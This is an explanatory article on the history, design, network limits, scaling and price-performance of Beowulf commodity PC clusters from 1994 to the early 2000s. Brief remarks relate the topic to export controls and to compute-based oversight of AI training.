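# Beowulf clusters: cheap supercomputing from ordinary parts, and what it means for controlling AI training

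## What a Beowulf cluster is and how it began

A Beowulf cluster is a supercomputer that its owners assemble from mass-market PCs, an ordinary office network and free software. Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker built the first one from sixteen PCs in 1994 at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. Until then, a scientist who needed a parallel computer usually had to buy one from a specialist manufacturer for millions of dollars or wait for time on somebody else's.

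The change matters for policy as well as for science. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, and some laws now use computing power to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) developers to supervise. Such rules are easiest to enforce when large amounts of computing come from a few sellers who know their customers, but a Beowulf can be built from ordinary parts without such a seller.

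### Terms and sizes

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.15. The total work in a computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The prefixes mega, giga, tera, peta and exa start at a million and go up in steps of a thousand, so one gigaFLOP/s is a billion operations a second. A person doing one sum every second on a calculator, without sleeping, would need nearly 32 years to do what a machine running at that speed does in one second.

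In *Donald Becker* (2005), Becker told Jackson that a cluster is one system made from machines that can each run on their own, joined by software and a network. Each machine is called a node. In 1994 a node was an ordinary office desktop PC, and sixteen of them took up about as much room as a bookcase.

The network that joins the nodes is called the interconnect, and it can be described largely by its bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. Standard Ethernet, the usual office network of the time, carried 10 megabits per second, enough to send the text of a long novel in a little under a second. Latency is how long a message takes to begin arriving. A lorry full of disks has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours. Delays inside a cluster are tiny, but they add up. In a ten-thousandth of a second, a machine running at one gigaFLOP/s could do 100,000 operations.

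### Supercomputing before 1994

Two designs dominated the field. A vector supercomputer had one or a few very fast custom processors, which applied the same instruction to a whole row of numbers. The Cray-1 of 1976 made this type a commercial success. It peaked at 100 megaFLOP/s and cost roughly $3 million, according to Bell's *A Brief History of Supercomputing*, though Bader's *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (2026) puts the price at up to $10 million. The first Cray-2s, in 1985, cost $12 million to $17 million. The rival design, the massively parallel machine, spread the work over hundreds or thousands of microprocessors and connected them with a network the manufacturer had designed for that product.

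Few people had a machine like this to themselves. *Beowulf-Class PC Clusters*, the Computer History Museum's abstract of a talk Sterling gave in April 2000, gives the example of Cray's C-90, which had a peak speed of 16 gigaFLOP/s. Most of its users ran their programs on a single processor with a peak of 1 gigaFLOP/s, while other people used the rest. Scientists cut down their simulations to fit the share they could get, ran them on desktop workstations, or never ran them at all.

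Custom hardware also wasted programming effort. In *Beowulf History*, Merkey recalls that university groups kept building one-of-a-kind parallel machines around special linking chips, and that each machine tended to last about as long as its students stayed in graduate school. Commercial vendors added special features that programmers could use only by writing in that vendor's style, so when a product line ended, the software often had no other machine to run on.

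### Forerunners

Sterling and Becker did not invent clustering. Robert G. Brown of Duke University writes in *Historical Perspective and Religious Homage* (2004) that no single group did, and that the idea developed over a long period along with the free tools that made it practical. The most important of these at first was PVM (Parallel Virtual Machine), a library that let programs on separate computers send each other data and so work on one problem. MPI (Message Passing Interface), a later standard for the same job, gradually took over.

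Other groups had tried to use the idle time of existing machines. Condor, a project that Miron Livny led at the University of Wisconsin, set out to make a building full of desktop computers behave like one large computer. This approach suits jobs that split into independent parts, such as running one program many times on different inputs. At Berkeley, David Culler's Network of Workstations (NOW) aimed for tighter cooperation between machines, using a custom network interface. NOW ran at about the same time as Beowulf, so it was as much a contemporary as a predecessor. Bell credits the two projects with ten to a hundred times more performance per dollar than the proprietary machines.

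Bader says he built a cluster of Intel PCs in 1993, using FreeBSD, another free operating system. He later designed a competing Linux machine, called Roadrunner, and has a stake in how people tell this history, but his general point agrees with Brown's. Brown does credit the NASA pair with being, as far as he knows, the first to conceive of a dedicated supercomputer made of commodity parts and running entirely on open-source software. He thinks their more lasting contribution was to give scattered users of PVM and MPI a shared name, website and mailing list.

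### The first machine

The project began with a fairly narrow need among NASA's Earth and space scientists, who worked with large data sets from satellites and simulations. A typical workstation lacked the disk space to hold these data sets, so they usually sat on a shared file server and crossed the office network repeatedly during a working session. *Beowulf* (Ridge, Becker and colleagues, 1997) explains that the programme therefore included an item called the "Gigaflops Scientific Workstation", whose main aim was to shorten the time a user spent waiting. A 1998 NASA workshop assessment, quoted by Bader, found that disk capacity and bandwidth affected that wait far more than arithmetic speed did.

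The project also had a cost limit of $50,000, about the price of a high-end scientific workstation, for a target speed of one gigaFLOP/s. Sterling told *Government Technology*, in an interview excerpted in Linux Today's *Beowulf*, that the machine had to be cheap enough to dedicate to a single user, and supercomputers were too expensive for that. One gigaFLOP/s was also the peak speed of the single processor that most C-90 users ran on, so NASA in effect wanted to give a scientist one user's share of a supercomputer permanently.

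Becker came to the project because he had failed to start something similar elsewhere. He had met Sterling as a student at MIT, where Sterling taught. In the early 1990s he worked at a research centre that served the National Security Agency, but he was most interested in writing open-source network drivers, the software through which an operating system controls a network card. He recalls in *Ten Years of Beowulf (a look back)* that his bosses would not let him continue his driver work. Sterling had a NASA research contract and brought him in. Becker told Jackson that many people in high-performance computing rejected the cluster idea without considering it, and that even small grants met resistance. Events had proved him right by then, so he may have exaggerated a little.

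Jackson dates the idea to early 1993, while Merkey says the two men sketched the design in late 1993 and started the project in early 1994. They built the prototype during 1994 with their colleagues John Dorband and Dan Jacob, and called it Wiglaf, after the hero's companion in the Old English poem Beowulf. The project got its name in a hurry. Bader cites a 2020 NASA publication in which Sterling admitted that he had a copy of the poem in his office when an administrator telephoned to demand a name, and that he expected nobody would ever hear of the project. Its creators had for years presented the name as a fitting emblem for a fight against giants.

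Wiglaf had sixteen nodes, each with one Intel 486 processor. Sources disagree about the processors' speed. Cohen (1999), in *Computing with Beowulf*, gives 100 MHz, while a 2004 *Wired News* article, which Dempsey quotes, gives 66 MHz and names the chip as the 486 DX4. According to Bader's chronology, the team began with 66 MHz chips and replaced them with 100 MHz DX4s at the end of 1994, which probably explains the disagreement. Bell, Bader and *Wired News* all put the price at about $40,000. The $50,000 figure that often appears beside it was NASA's ceiling.

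Sixteen processors produced more traffic than one 10-megabit Ethernet could carry, and Ethernet switches, which send each message only to the node that needs it, were still expensive. Becker rewrote his Linux drivers to spread the traffic over two parallel Ethernets, which programs could treat as a single network. This technique, called channel bonding, doubled the bandwidth but did not reduce latency. Linux was young and unfinished in 1994, but it suited this work because anyone could read and change its source code without the legal complications that came with Unix. Becker went on to write most of its Ethernet drivers.

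Cohen reports that the first Beowulf ran real applications at 50 megaFLOP/s, about a twentieth of its goal of one gigaFLOP/s. Some later summaries, including the University of Alberta's *Beowulf*, wrongly say that the $40,000 machine of 1994 reached that goal. Two other clusters reached it in 1996, one shared by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Caltech, the other at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Both ran cosmology simulations, and each cost about $50,000.

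Those two machines also had sixteen processors each. The twentyfold gain came largely from better parts, although the comparison is rough because the programs were different too. Intel had released the 200 MHz Pentium Pro, and Fast Ethernet carried 100 megabits per second, up from 10 for the older kind. NASA had not paid to develop either product. Ridge and colleagues estimated in 1997 that PC processors had more than doubled in speed in each of the previous four years, driven by a market about a hundred times the size of the workstation market. Anyone who could build a cluster from PCs could buy these faster parts at retail prices.

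### What makes a cluster a Beowulf

Ridge and colleagues start from a looser category they call a "Pile-of-PCs", which has mass-market components, processors dedicated to the cluster and a private network. The last two conditions separate it from harvested workstations. Nodes in a parallel program regularly wait for each other, so one machine slowed by its owner's work can hold up all the rest. Dedicated processors avoid this problem, and because they don't need to respond quickly to a person at a keyboard, operators can tune them for steady throughput. A private network carries only the program's own traffic, which makes delays more predictable.

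A Beowulf adds stricter rules to this. It contains no custom components, and a builder can get each kind of part from several vendors. The operating system and parallel programming tools are freely available, and builders change them as little as possible. People who improve the design or the software share their improvements with the community. The capacity to read and write data should also grow with the cluster. This rule came from NASA's disk problem, and it is why the early designs put disks in every node.

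The ban on custom parts did most to fix the boundary. ASCI Red, a machine that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 1996 and 1997, used 9,216 processors of the same Pentium Pro type as the Beowulfs of the day. Sterling nevertheless ruled it out of the class, since its network was Intel's own design. (Its main operating software was proprietary too.)

Myrinet was harder to classify. Myricom sold this fast network to any buyer from a catalogue, but it was hardly a mass-market product. The 1998 assessment suggested spending about a quarter of a cluster's total cost on the network, which then meant $530 to $600 per node, and a Myrinet card alone cost about $1,400. Beowulf builders left it out. Bader used it in Roadrunner because he counted anything a vendor sells without custom engineering as a commodity. Everyday usage soon became looser than either definition, and Bell was happy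 to include clusters that ran Windows.

The builders' ambitions were modest. In a 1995 paper that Bader quotes, Sterling and his co-authors described Beowulf as a single-user machine "only intended to exploit the first order of magnitude in parallelism", which in practice meant tens of processors. Two years later, the team wrote that the approach complemented the supercomputer industry's products rather than competed with them. Bader has a motive for stressing these passages, since they leave room for Roadrunner as the first true Linux supercomputer, but the Beowulf team did write them.

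### Why no vendor could withhold the design

Sterling said in Route Fifty's *Tera Rex* (1999) that the group had wanted "user-driven, vendor-independent" systems. The motive was convenience and price, because scientists were tired of buying everything again and rewriting their programs whenever a manufacturer changed course or went out of business. This independence had a side effect that later mattered to export officials.

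The manufacturer of a Cray controlled its processor, network, operating system and repair service. It could refuse a customer, and a government could order it to do so. No single company could withhold a Beowulf in this way. Ridge and colleagues count it as an advantage that no single vendor owned the rights. Many firms made essentially identical motherboards, disk controllers and network cards, which fitted together through published standards such as Ethernet and the PCI bus. If one supplier turned a buyer away, the buyer could put another firm's card in the same slot. No two Beowulfs had exactly the same hardware, although they all ran the same software.

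That software was even harder to restrict. Most of Linux came under the GNU General Public License, which guarantees access to the source code and requires no per-node fee, so a builder could copy one system onto sixteen machines or a thousand. The community published its improvements, so newcomers also got the accumulated work of NASA and the universities. In 1999 MIT Press published the instructions as a book, *How to Build a Beowulf*, by Sterling, Becker and two colleagues. Soon afterwards, Bell thought that any technical high school could buy and assemble the parts.

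This argument is weakest for processors, since far fewer companies made them than made motherboards. But so many of Intel's chips were sold in ordinary PCs, through so many shops, that nobody could have identified the sixteen going into a cluster. Skill was a more serious constraint. Merkey calls learning to build and run a Beowulf a considerable investment, and Ridge and colleagues warn that programs had to tolerate long latencies, which made them much harder to write than ordinary sequential code. A faster network such as Myrinet could avoid that problem, but Myrinet had to be bought from Myricom, so the builder again depended on a single supplier.

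## How a cluster computes, and what its network limits

How much speed a cluster lost by using ordinary Ethernet depended heavily on the program. Hill reports in *I'm Not Going to Pay a Lot for This Supercomputer!* that one cosmology run on Loki, the sixteen-processor cluster that Los Alamos built in 1996, followed 9.75 million particles through 750 time steps and took almost ten days.

### One job from start to finish

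Each particle represented a large mass of matter, and gravity pulls every particle towards every other. In each time step, the program worked out the total pull on each particle, moved all the particles a short distance, and started again from their new positions. Handling every pair separately would have taken about 95 trillion calculations per step. Loki's program needed about 26 billion because it used a treecode, a method that sorts particles into cubes within cubes and treats the particles in a distant cube as a single mass.

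*The Space Simulator* (Warren, Fryer and Goda, 2003) describes how the code divides this work among the nodes. The code threads a line through space so that particles close together on the line are mostly close together in space, then cuts the line into one piece per node. The pieces contain roughly equal amounts of work rather than equal numbers of particles, because a particle in a dense clump needs more calculations. If one node got all the clumps, the others would have to wait for it.

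Each node then computes the forces on its own particles. Most of the data for this is already in its memory, since the nearest particles matter most and require the finest detail. When a calculation requires data from another node, the program sends a request, queues that calculation and works on a different one until the reply comes. It also bundles small requests together, so that each bundle incurs the network's latency only once. At the end of the step the nodes combine a few totals and move their particles, and the program redraws the boundaries as the clumps grow and drift. On Loki the whole cycle took about twenty minutes.

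No node in a cluster can read another node's memory directly, so the programmer has to write explicit instructions to send and receive data, a style called message passing. Every node typically runs a copy of the same program, and each copy can look up its own number and the total number of copies. For example, copy 3 calls a "send" function with some data and a destination, and copy 7 calls the matching "receive". PVM and MPI supply these functions in a standard form, which made programs easy to move between machines. Ridge and colleagues report that the gravity code, written for a commercial parallel machine, ran on the clusters after a simple recompile.

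MPI defines what its functions do, but somebody has to write the library that implements them. The free libraries of the time were meant to run on almost any machine, and nobody had tuned them for Fast Ethernet. The Los Alamos group wrote its own small library with the twenty or so most common functions, and Hill says it nearly doubled the message bandwidth. In *Avalon*, Warren, Hagberg and colleagues put a later version at about 2,000 lines of code, compared with 250,000 for MPICH, one of the standard free libraries.

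Some steps need a number from every node. To check that a simulation conserves energy, for example, the program has to add up the energy of all the particles, wherever they are. The operation that does this is all-reduce: all nodes combine their results, and each receives the total. They could all send their figures to one node, but its single link would soon clog. A better way is for nodes to swap subtotals in pairs, then for each to swap the new subtotal with a node from another pair, and so on. Sixteen nodes finish in four rounds and 128 nodes in seven. Every round costs at least one latency, and nobody gets the total until the slowest node has contributed. (Training an AI model across many chips usually depends on the same operation, with much more data each time.)

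A broadcast, which sends one node's data to all the others, is simpler but faces a similar delay. Fast Ethernet takes 1.6 milliseconds to carry 20 kilobytes once, according to Southwest Research Institute's *Collective Communication Optimization in Beowulf Clusters*. A conventional MPI broadcast sends a series of separate copies, so it takes longer as the cluster grows. The institute instead used multicast, in which the network hardware copies one message to every node, and the broadcast time stayed nearly constant regardless of cluster size.

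### What Linux, channel bonding and switches contributed

Linux gave cluster builders access to the network code. When Los Alamos built Avalon, a larger cluster, in 1998, one of the builders rewrote the network driver to make it faster. His colleague David Neal told Route Fifty, in *70 CPUs add up to big power* (1998), that being able to change the operating system's core had contributed significantly to the machine's success.

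Reschke, Sterling and colleagues explain in *A Design Study of Alternative Network Topologies for the Beowulf Parallel Workstation* how channel bonding worked on the first Beowulf. The driver gave both network cards in a node the same hardware address, alternated outgoing packets between them, and treated every incoming packet as if it had arrived on the main card. But each of the two Ethernets was still a shared wire that carried one packet at a time, so the sixteen nodes could have only two packets in transit at once.

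The team then used the same cards to connect the sixteen nodes in a four-by-four grid, with a separate short Ethernet for every row and every column. Each node could reach six others directly and needed one of those six to forward its messages to the remaining nine. Total throughput between direct neighbours was almost four times that of the bonded pair. Throughput was lower for forwarded messages, because each one occupied two Ethernets and took up processor time on the node in between.

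Switches, which can pass many messages at once, were cheap enough by 1998 for Avalon to connect 140 nodes through four of them, with a fifth joining the four. That moved the bottleneck to the links between switches. Each of the four had three one-gigabit links to the fifth, but its 35 or so nodes could together send 3.5 gigabits a second. The problem was worse on the Space Simulator, a 294-node cluster built at Los Alamos in 2002. When sixteen of its nodes each sent data at up to one gigabit a second to sixteen nodes on another module of the same switch, only about 6 gigabits a second got through. The link between its two switches also limited the performance of programs that used more than about 256 processors.

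A large cluster could use bigger switches, but these were expensive. *High Performance Commodity Networking in a 512-CPU Teraflop Beowulf Cluster* describes a cheaper design, in which 256 nodes shared a stack of ordinary 24-port switches and each node also forwarded traffic for others through a second network port. This design resembled the old Beowulf grid. It provided 128 gigabits a second between the two halves of the machine, enough for every node in one half to send to the other half at full speed.

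### When more nodes stop helping

A rough formula shows how these costs add up:

time per step = work / number of nodes + latency × messages + data / bandwidth

Here, work is the time one node would need on its own, and messages and data are what each node sends in a step. In an invented example, a job has 10 seconds of work and latency is 100 microseconds, slightly more than the 79 to 87 microseconds that Warren and colleagues measured on the Space Simulator. Each node sends ten messages to every other node, and its messages total 2.5 megabytes regardless of the number of nodes. Fast Ethernet carries 12.5 megabytes a second, so sending that data takes 0.2 seconds.

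| Nodes | Computing (s) | Latency (s) | Data (s) | Total (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.625 | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.840 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.049 | 0.2 | 0.449 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.2 | 0.399 | 25 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.2 | 0.449 | 22 |

The job runs well on 16 nodes and fastest on 100. On 200 nodes it takes as long as on 50, so the 150 extra nodes gain the owner nothing. Bonding two Ethernets would halve the data time and cut the 100-node total to about 0.3 seconds. The job would still run fastest on 100 nodes, because bonding doesn't change latency. Cutting latency to a quarter would raise that number to 200.

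The formula is crude. A program that computes while it waits, as the treecode does, can hide part of the communication time, while congestion in the switches can make communication slower than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out overhead, the processor time that a node spends handling each message, which the node cannot hide by doing other work. For *Effects of Communication Latency, Overhead, and Bandwidth in a Cluster Architecture*, Martin, Vahdat and colleagues (1997) built a cluster on which they could vary latency, overhead and bandwidth separately. Zabel (1996), in *Analysis of Intertask Communication in PVM Computations on Workstation Clusters*, notes that message latency often limits the speedup on clusters of ordinary workstations running PVM.

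### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit that applies even if communication takes no time. Most programs have some part that cannot be split, and during that part all but one of the nodes are idle. If that part takes a share s of the running time on one node, then N nodes give a speedup of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N). With s at 5%, 100 nodes give a speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17, and no number of nodes can raise it above 20.

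John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in 1988 that people with a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem in about the same time, rather than the same problem faster. Suppose the part of a job that cannot be split takes 5% of the running time on the 100-node machine. A single node would take 0.05 + 0.95 × 100 = 95.05 times as long, so the speedup is about 95.

Both calculations are correct and consistent with each other. In Gustafson's enlarged problem, the part that cannot be split is only about 0.05% of the work a single node would have to do, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives 95. The disagreement is about how people use computers, and whether the part that cannot be split stays small as problems grow.

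For much of science Gustafson seems to have been right. Warren reports in *2HOT* that by 2013 improved versions of the gravity code were running simulations with 69 billion particles, about 7,000 times as many as in the Loki run, and that he had measured the code on up to 262,144 processors. On a smaller scale, Avalon's 140 nodes reached 34.5 gigaFLOP/s on 11 September 1998 on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations. They reached 47.7 the next day, after more memory was added. Extra memory allows a bigger set of equations, and as the set grows, the arithmetic grows faster than the data the nodes exchange, so the network takes a smaller share of the time.

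Adding nodes speeds up a fixed job only up to a point. The Space Simulator's owners ran models of exploding stars for 150,000 time steps on 32 processors each. Each model took roughly four months, or a little over a minute per step. A larger machine could follow more particles, and it could shorten each step until communication delays outweighed the time saved. But no node can start a step until the previous one is finished, so 150,000 nodes can't run the 150,000 steps at the same time.

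### Loosely and tightly coupled problems

Codebreaking is a good example of a loosely coupled problem, one whose parts rarely communicate. In 1998 Avalon joined a public challenge set by Certicom, a cryptography company, to break a code based on elliptic curves. Breaking it took 47 people 25 days and 21.6 trillion elliptic-curve operations. Each computer could search on its own for long periods and report only an occasional result, so the internet was a fast enough connection. Avalon contributed more than any other group, running the search in the background while it did other work.

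In a tightly coupled problem, the parts communicate constantly. NASA's conjugate gradient benchmark solves a set of equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and each improvement needs irregular exchanges between nodes and sums across all of them. Warren and colleagues compared the Space Simulator cluster on this test with ASCI Q, a Los Alamos supercomputer that had a specialised network. With 64 processors on each machine, the cluster ran at 80% of ASCI Q's speed. On a larger version of the test with 256 processors each, it ran at 48%. On BT, a NASA benchmark that does more arithmetic between messages, the cluster ran at 76% of ASCI Q's speed with 64 processors and 78% with 256.

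Gravity with a treecode falls somewhere in between. Loki, its Caltech twin Hyglac and Intel's ASCI Red all used the same 200 MHz processor, so the differences in their performance come largely from how the makers connected the parts. Loki's sixteen processors each sustained 80 megaFLOP/s on a standard test run. When the two groups joined Loki and Hyglac into one 32-node machine at a conference in 1996, the rate fell to 68.4 megaFLOP/s per processor. ASCI Red achieved the same rate with 6,800 processors. If its processors also started from about 80, ASCI Red lost as much speed per processor at 6,800 processors on Intel's network as the joined machine lost at 32 on Ethernet, though a cluster put together at a conference was probably not performing at its best.

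ASCI Red's links between nodes had 32 times the bandwidth of Fast Ethernet in each direction. *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, by Mattson and Henry, lists 800 megabytes a second, but that is the total for both directions, or 400 each way. Fast Ethernet's 12.5 megabytes a second is a one-way figure, and a switched link can carry the same amount the other way at the same time. Dividing 800 by 12.5 would therefore overstate the ratio as 64 to 1.

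How much bandwidth a cluster needs also depends on the speed of its processors. In the time it took to send one byte, a node running at peak speed could do one operation on ASCI Red, 16 on Loki and about 85 on Avalon. Avalon was a much faster machine than Loki, but its processors had over five times the peak speed and were connected by the same kind of Ethernet, so its programs had to do more computation per byte sent to keep the processors busy.

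### Why peak speed misleads

A machine's peak speed is the number of operations per second its processors could do if each completed as many as possible on every clock tick. It is easy to calculate without access to the machine. Mattson and Henry write that computers rarely approach their peak speed, although Intel had every reason to advertise it. TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, ranks them by their measured speed on the Linpack benchmark and lists both numbers. Its entry for Avalon gives 48.6 gigaFLOP/s on Linpack and a peak of 149.2, so Avalon reached about a third of its peak. An ordinary scientific program reached an even smaller share.

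| Machine | Linpack (gigaFLOP/s) | Share of peak | Gravity code (gigaFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1,340 | 73% | 465 | 34% |
| Avalon | 48.6 | 33% | 16.2 | 12% |
| Space Simulator | 757 | 52% | 180 | 12% |

(Each share refers to the peak of the processors in that run. The gravity runs used fewer processors than the Linpack runs on ASCI Red and Avalon.)

Much of a cluster's lost performance occurs inside each node rather than in the network. One Space Simulator node running Linpack alone reached 3.3 gigaFLOP/s out of a peak of 5.06. At that rate, 288 nodes with a perfect network would have reached 951 gigaFLOP/s. The real cluster reached 757, so running the nodes together lost about a fifth. Six months earlier the cluster had reached only 665, and its builders credited most of the improvement to switching to a better message library.

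The evidence for Avalon is thinner. The team logged 0.4 gigaFLOP/s on a test node of a slightly different model, after a better mathematics routine had doubled its speed. If the production nodes were similar, 140 of them would have reached 56 gigaFLOP/s before any network losses, and Avalon's low efficiency was mostly due to its processors and software. But the production nodes may well have been faster, in which case the network caused more of the inefficiency.

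Within the node, programs often lose speed because memory cannot deliver numbers as fast as the processor can use them. Warren and colleagues tested this by slowing down parts of a Space Simulator node. When they slowed the memory to 60% of its normal speed, the conjugate gradient benchmark also fell to about 60%, while Linpack still ran at 87%. When they slowed only the processor, to 75%, conjugate gradient still ran at 88%. For programs like conjugate gradient, buying a faster processor alone would have raised the node's theoretical peak speed but been largely a waste of money.

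Even the speed a program achieves can be misleading. *Pentium Pro inside*, an entry for a 1997 supercomputing prize, describes two ways of simulating gravity on ASCI Red. The direct method, which calculates the force between every pair of particles, ran at 635 gigaFLOP/s with a million particles. The treecode sustained only 170 gigaFLOP/s, on fewer processors, over a run of more than nine hours with 322 million particles. Its rate was lower because it is designed to avoid arithmetic, but that also makes it much faster at simulating large numbers of particles. At the roughly 38 operations per pair that Loki's figures imply, the direct method would have needed about ten weeks to advance 322 million particles by one time step.

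### What running a self-built cluster demands

A supplier delivered Avalon's first 70 nodes, already assembled, on 10 April 1998, and the machine was working three days later. It started with borrowed network cards because the ones the team had ordered did not work with a new revision of the motherboard. "Building it was pretty easy compared with programming," Warren told Route Fifty in *DOE earns kudos for building fast supercomputer from spare parts* (1998).

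Four people looked after Avalon in their spare time, spending under ten hours a week on it between them. They also wrote tools that a vendor would normally have supplied, such as a 200-line script that ran one command on all the nodes at once. Their message library connected nodes using TCP, the internet's standard method for reliable delivery. This worked poorly once a program used more than about 100 processors, apparently because Linux was slow at watching so many connections.

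The building caused more downtime than the computers did. Avalon drew about 18 kilowatts, nearly all of which became heat in one room. The team first logged water on the floor in July 1998, and from then until January the air conditioning failed, was repaired and failed again. Half the nodes stayed off over Christmas. A March request for extra electrical wiring took until September to fulfill.

Cheap parts also break, and a large cluster has many of them. While installing the Space Simulator, its builders found twenty faulty components, including six disks and four motherboards. Another 23 failed or came loose over the next nine months, about one every twelve days, and sixteen of those were disks. This hardly matters for codebreaking, because the other nodes keep working. In a tightly coupled program, one failed node stops the whole job, so a four-month run on the entire machine would probably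 be interrupted around ten times. Such programs have to save their state to disk regularly so they can restart from the last copy.

ASCI Red's buyers paid Intel to deal with failures. The machine had spare nodes already connected, technicians could replace failed parts while it ran, and it could save its entire memory in about five minutes. Even so, the target was for a single program to run only a little over 50 hours between failures. Beowulf owners had to provide their own support, which Ridge and colleagues thought easy enough for a university or a national laboratory but not for a bank.

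## What commodity clusters cost compared with supercomputers

Owners put up with this work because the hardware was cheap. Warren and colleagues list Loki's parts at $51,379 in September 1996. Linux Journal's *Table 2. Price/Performance Summary* lists a 64-processor IBM SP-2, a commercial parallel machine, at $3.52 million that November. The SP-2 was also much faster, so a fair comparison needs the price per unit of speed, usually expressed in dollars per megaFLOP/s.

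### Where the saving came from

Most of the saving came from sharing development costs with people who bought PCs for other reasons. Suppose a processor costs $100 million to design. A company that sells it in 50 million PCs has to recover $2 per machine, while a company that sells it in 500 supercomputers has to recover $200,000 per machine. These numbers are invented, but Hill counts PC buyers in the tens of millions and describes supercomputing as a market with almost no economy of scale. By 1996 several supercomputer makers were also using standard microprocessors, but they still had to design the network and the system software for a small number of customers.

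Warren and colleagues argue that supercomputer companies can't have been charging much more than they needed to, because so many of them went bankrupt. They guess that writing an operating system for a single type of machine may cost ten times as much as developing its hardware. Avalon's operating system, compilers and tools cost nothing.

Competition kept the price of the parts down. Los Alamos prepared to ask six vendors for quotes on Avalon's nodes. It could do this because the specification described an ordinary computer that any of them could build.

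The price of a cluster also depended on when it was bought. According to *Pentium Pro inside*, a system equivalent to Loki cost less than $30,000 by August 1997, and the Avalon team's timeline puts it below $25,000 at that month's spot prices. Ridge and colleagues note that a vendor's list of options may be months out of date, whereas a cluster builder can choose the best value available on the day. The Space Simulator's builders learned in mid-July 2002 that they had funding and settled the design by mid-August. Falling prices were a disadvantage after the purchase, since within a year Loki's owners could have replaced it for about half what they had paid.

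### Dollars per megaFLOP/s

The costs of these machines are unusually easy to find because their builders competed for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for practical parallel computing. One category rewarded performance per dollar. Under its rules, the cost included the list price of the processors, memory and any other equipment the program needed, but not the cost of running the machine.

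In 1997 the judges gave a single award to two entries from overlapping teams, one for the gravity simulation on ASCI Red and the other for the runs on Loki and Hyglac. They thought the price given for the clusters was a little low because it covered only unassembled parts. They estimated that a custom PC shop would charge for four hours of work per machine at $75 an hour, which adds $4,800, or about a tenth, to the price of a sixteen-node cluster. Avalon won a price-performance prize the following year.

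| Machine | Price | Program | Speed (megaFLOP/s) | Dollars per megaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loki (1996) | $51,379 | Gravity, ten-day run | 879 | 58 |
| Loki | $51,379 | Gravity, standard test | 1,280 | 40 |
| Hyglac (1996) | $48,500 | Fluid flow, 20-hour run | 950 | 51 |
| Avalon, 70 nodes (1998) | $152,175 | Gravity, 26-hour run | 6,780 | 22 |
| Avalon, 140 nodes (1998) | $313,082 | Gravity, standard test | 16,160 | 19 |
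| Avalon, 140 nodes | $313,082 | Linpack | 48,600 | 6.44 |
| Space Simulator (2002) | $483,855 | Gravity, standard test | 179,700 | 2.69 |
| Space Simulator | $483,855 | Linpack, October 2002 | 665,100 | 0.73 |
| Space Simulator | $483,855 | Linpack, April 2003 | 757,100 | 0.64 |

On the standard gravity test, the price per megaFLOP/s fell from $40 for Loki to $2.69 for the Space Simulator six years later, a factor of 15. Comparing Loki's $58 for gravity with the Space Simulator's 64 cents for Linpack gives a misleading factor of 91, because application speeds and Linpack speeds are not comparable. Loki's $58 also reflects a ten-day average from a research run that slowed down as it went on, after averaging 1,190 megaFLOP/s for the first ten hours.

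Warren and colleagues compare this with the chip industry's usual progress, which they take to be a doubling every eighteen months, or a factor of 16 over the same period. Clusters therefore became cheaper about as fast as their parts, which suggests that most of the gain came from the PC industry.

The network was sometimes a large part of a cluster's cost. Loki's network cards, switches and cables took about 26% of its budget. Avalon used the same kind of Fast Ethernet two years later, and its switches took only 13%, not counting the cards. The Space Simulator was the first of the three to use gigabit Ethernet, which was still expensive, and its cards and switches took 44%. Its two Foundry switches cost $186,175, about two and a half times as much as all 294 processors.

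Calvin University's *Microwulf* lists what later machines cost per megaFLOP/s of Linpack performance. KASY0, a cluster at the University of Kentucky, cost $39,454 in 2003, or 21 cents per megaFLOP/s. Microwulf cost $2,470, or 9.4 cents per megaFLOP/s. Virginia Tech's much bigger System X cost $5.7 million in 2004, or 47 cents per megaFLOP/s, more than twice KASY0's figure from the year before. KASY0 may have been an unusually good bargain, but larger clusters did not always have a lower price per unit of speed.

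Loki's gravity run was nearly identical to a simulation that had won the 1992 Gordon Bell Prize for performance on the Intel Delta, a 512-processor supercomputer. Five years later, a group with $50,000 could do almost the same calculation, though more slowly. On the standard test, the Delta was about eight times as fast as Loki.

### Loki beside the commercial machines of 1996

Linux Journal compared Loki with three commercial machines. In the last four rows, 3.3 means that a machine cost 3.3 times as much as Loki for the same performance.

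| | Loki | SGI Origin | IBM SP-2 | DEC AlphaServer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, November 1996 | $55,000 | $960,000 | $3,520,000 | $580,000 |
| Processors | 16 | 26 | 64 | 8 |
| NAS parallel benchmarks | 1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | no result |
| SPECint | 1 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 9.5 |
| SPECfp | 1 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Stream | 1 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

The NAS benchmarks are a set of NASA parallel tests that includes conjugate gradient and BT. On these tests, the Origin was 5.3 times as fast as Loki but cost over 17 times as much, so Loki delivered 3.3 times the performance per dollar. The SP-2 was nearly 17 times as fast as Loki at 64 times the price.

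The other measures test a single processor, so the network doesn't affect them. Loki did much better on one of these, SPECint, which tests whole-number work such as compiling programs. Its cost advantage there ranged from a factor of 7 to 16. PC processors were good at such work because PC users did a lot of it. On SPECfp, which tests the decimal arithmetic that simulations depend on, the advantage was only 2.6 to 5.8. On Stream, which measures how quickly memory supplies data, it was 12 against the AlphaServer but 1.8 against the SP-2. A physicist choosing between these machines had little use for SPECint, and would have found a tenfold saving in only one case on the other measures.

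Loki's advantage over the Origin was greater on the parallel programs than on SPECfp. With sixteen nodes and a switched network, ordinary Ethernet does not seem to have reduced the saving much.

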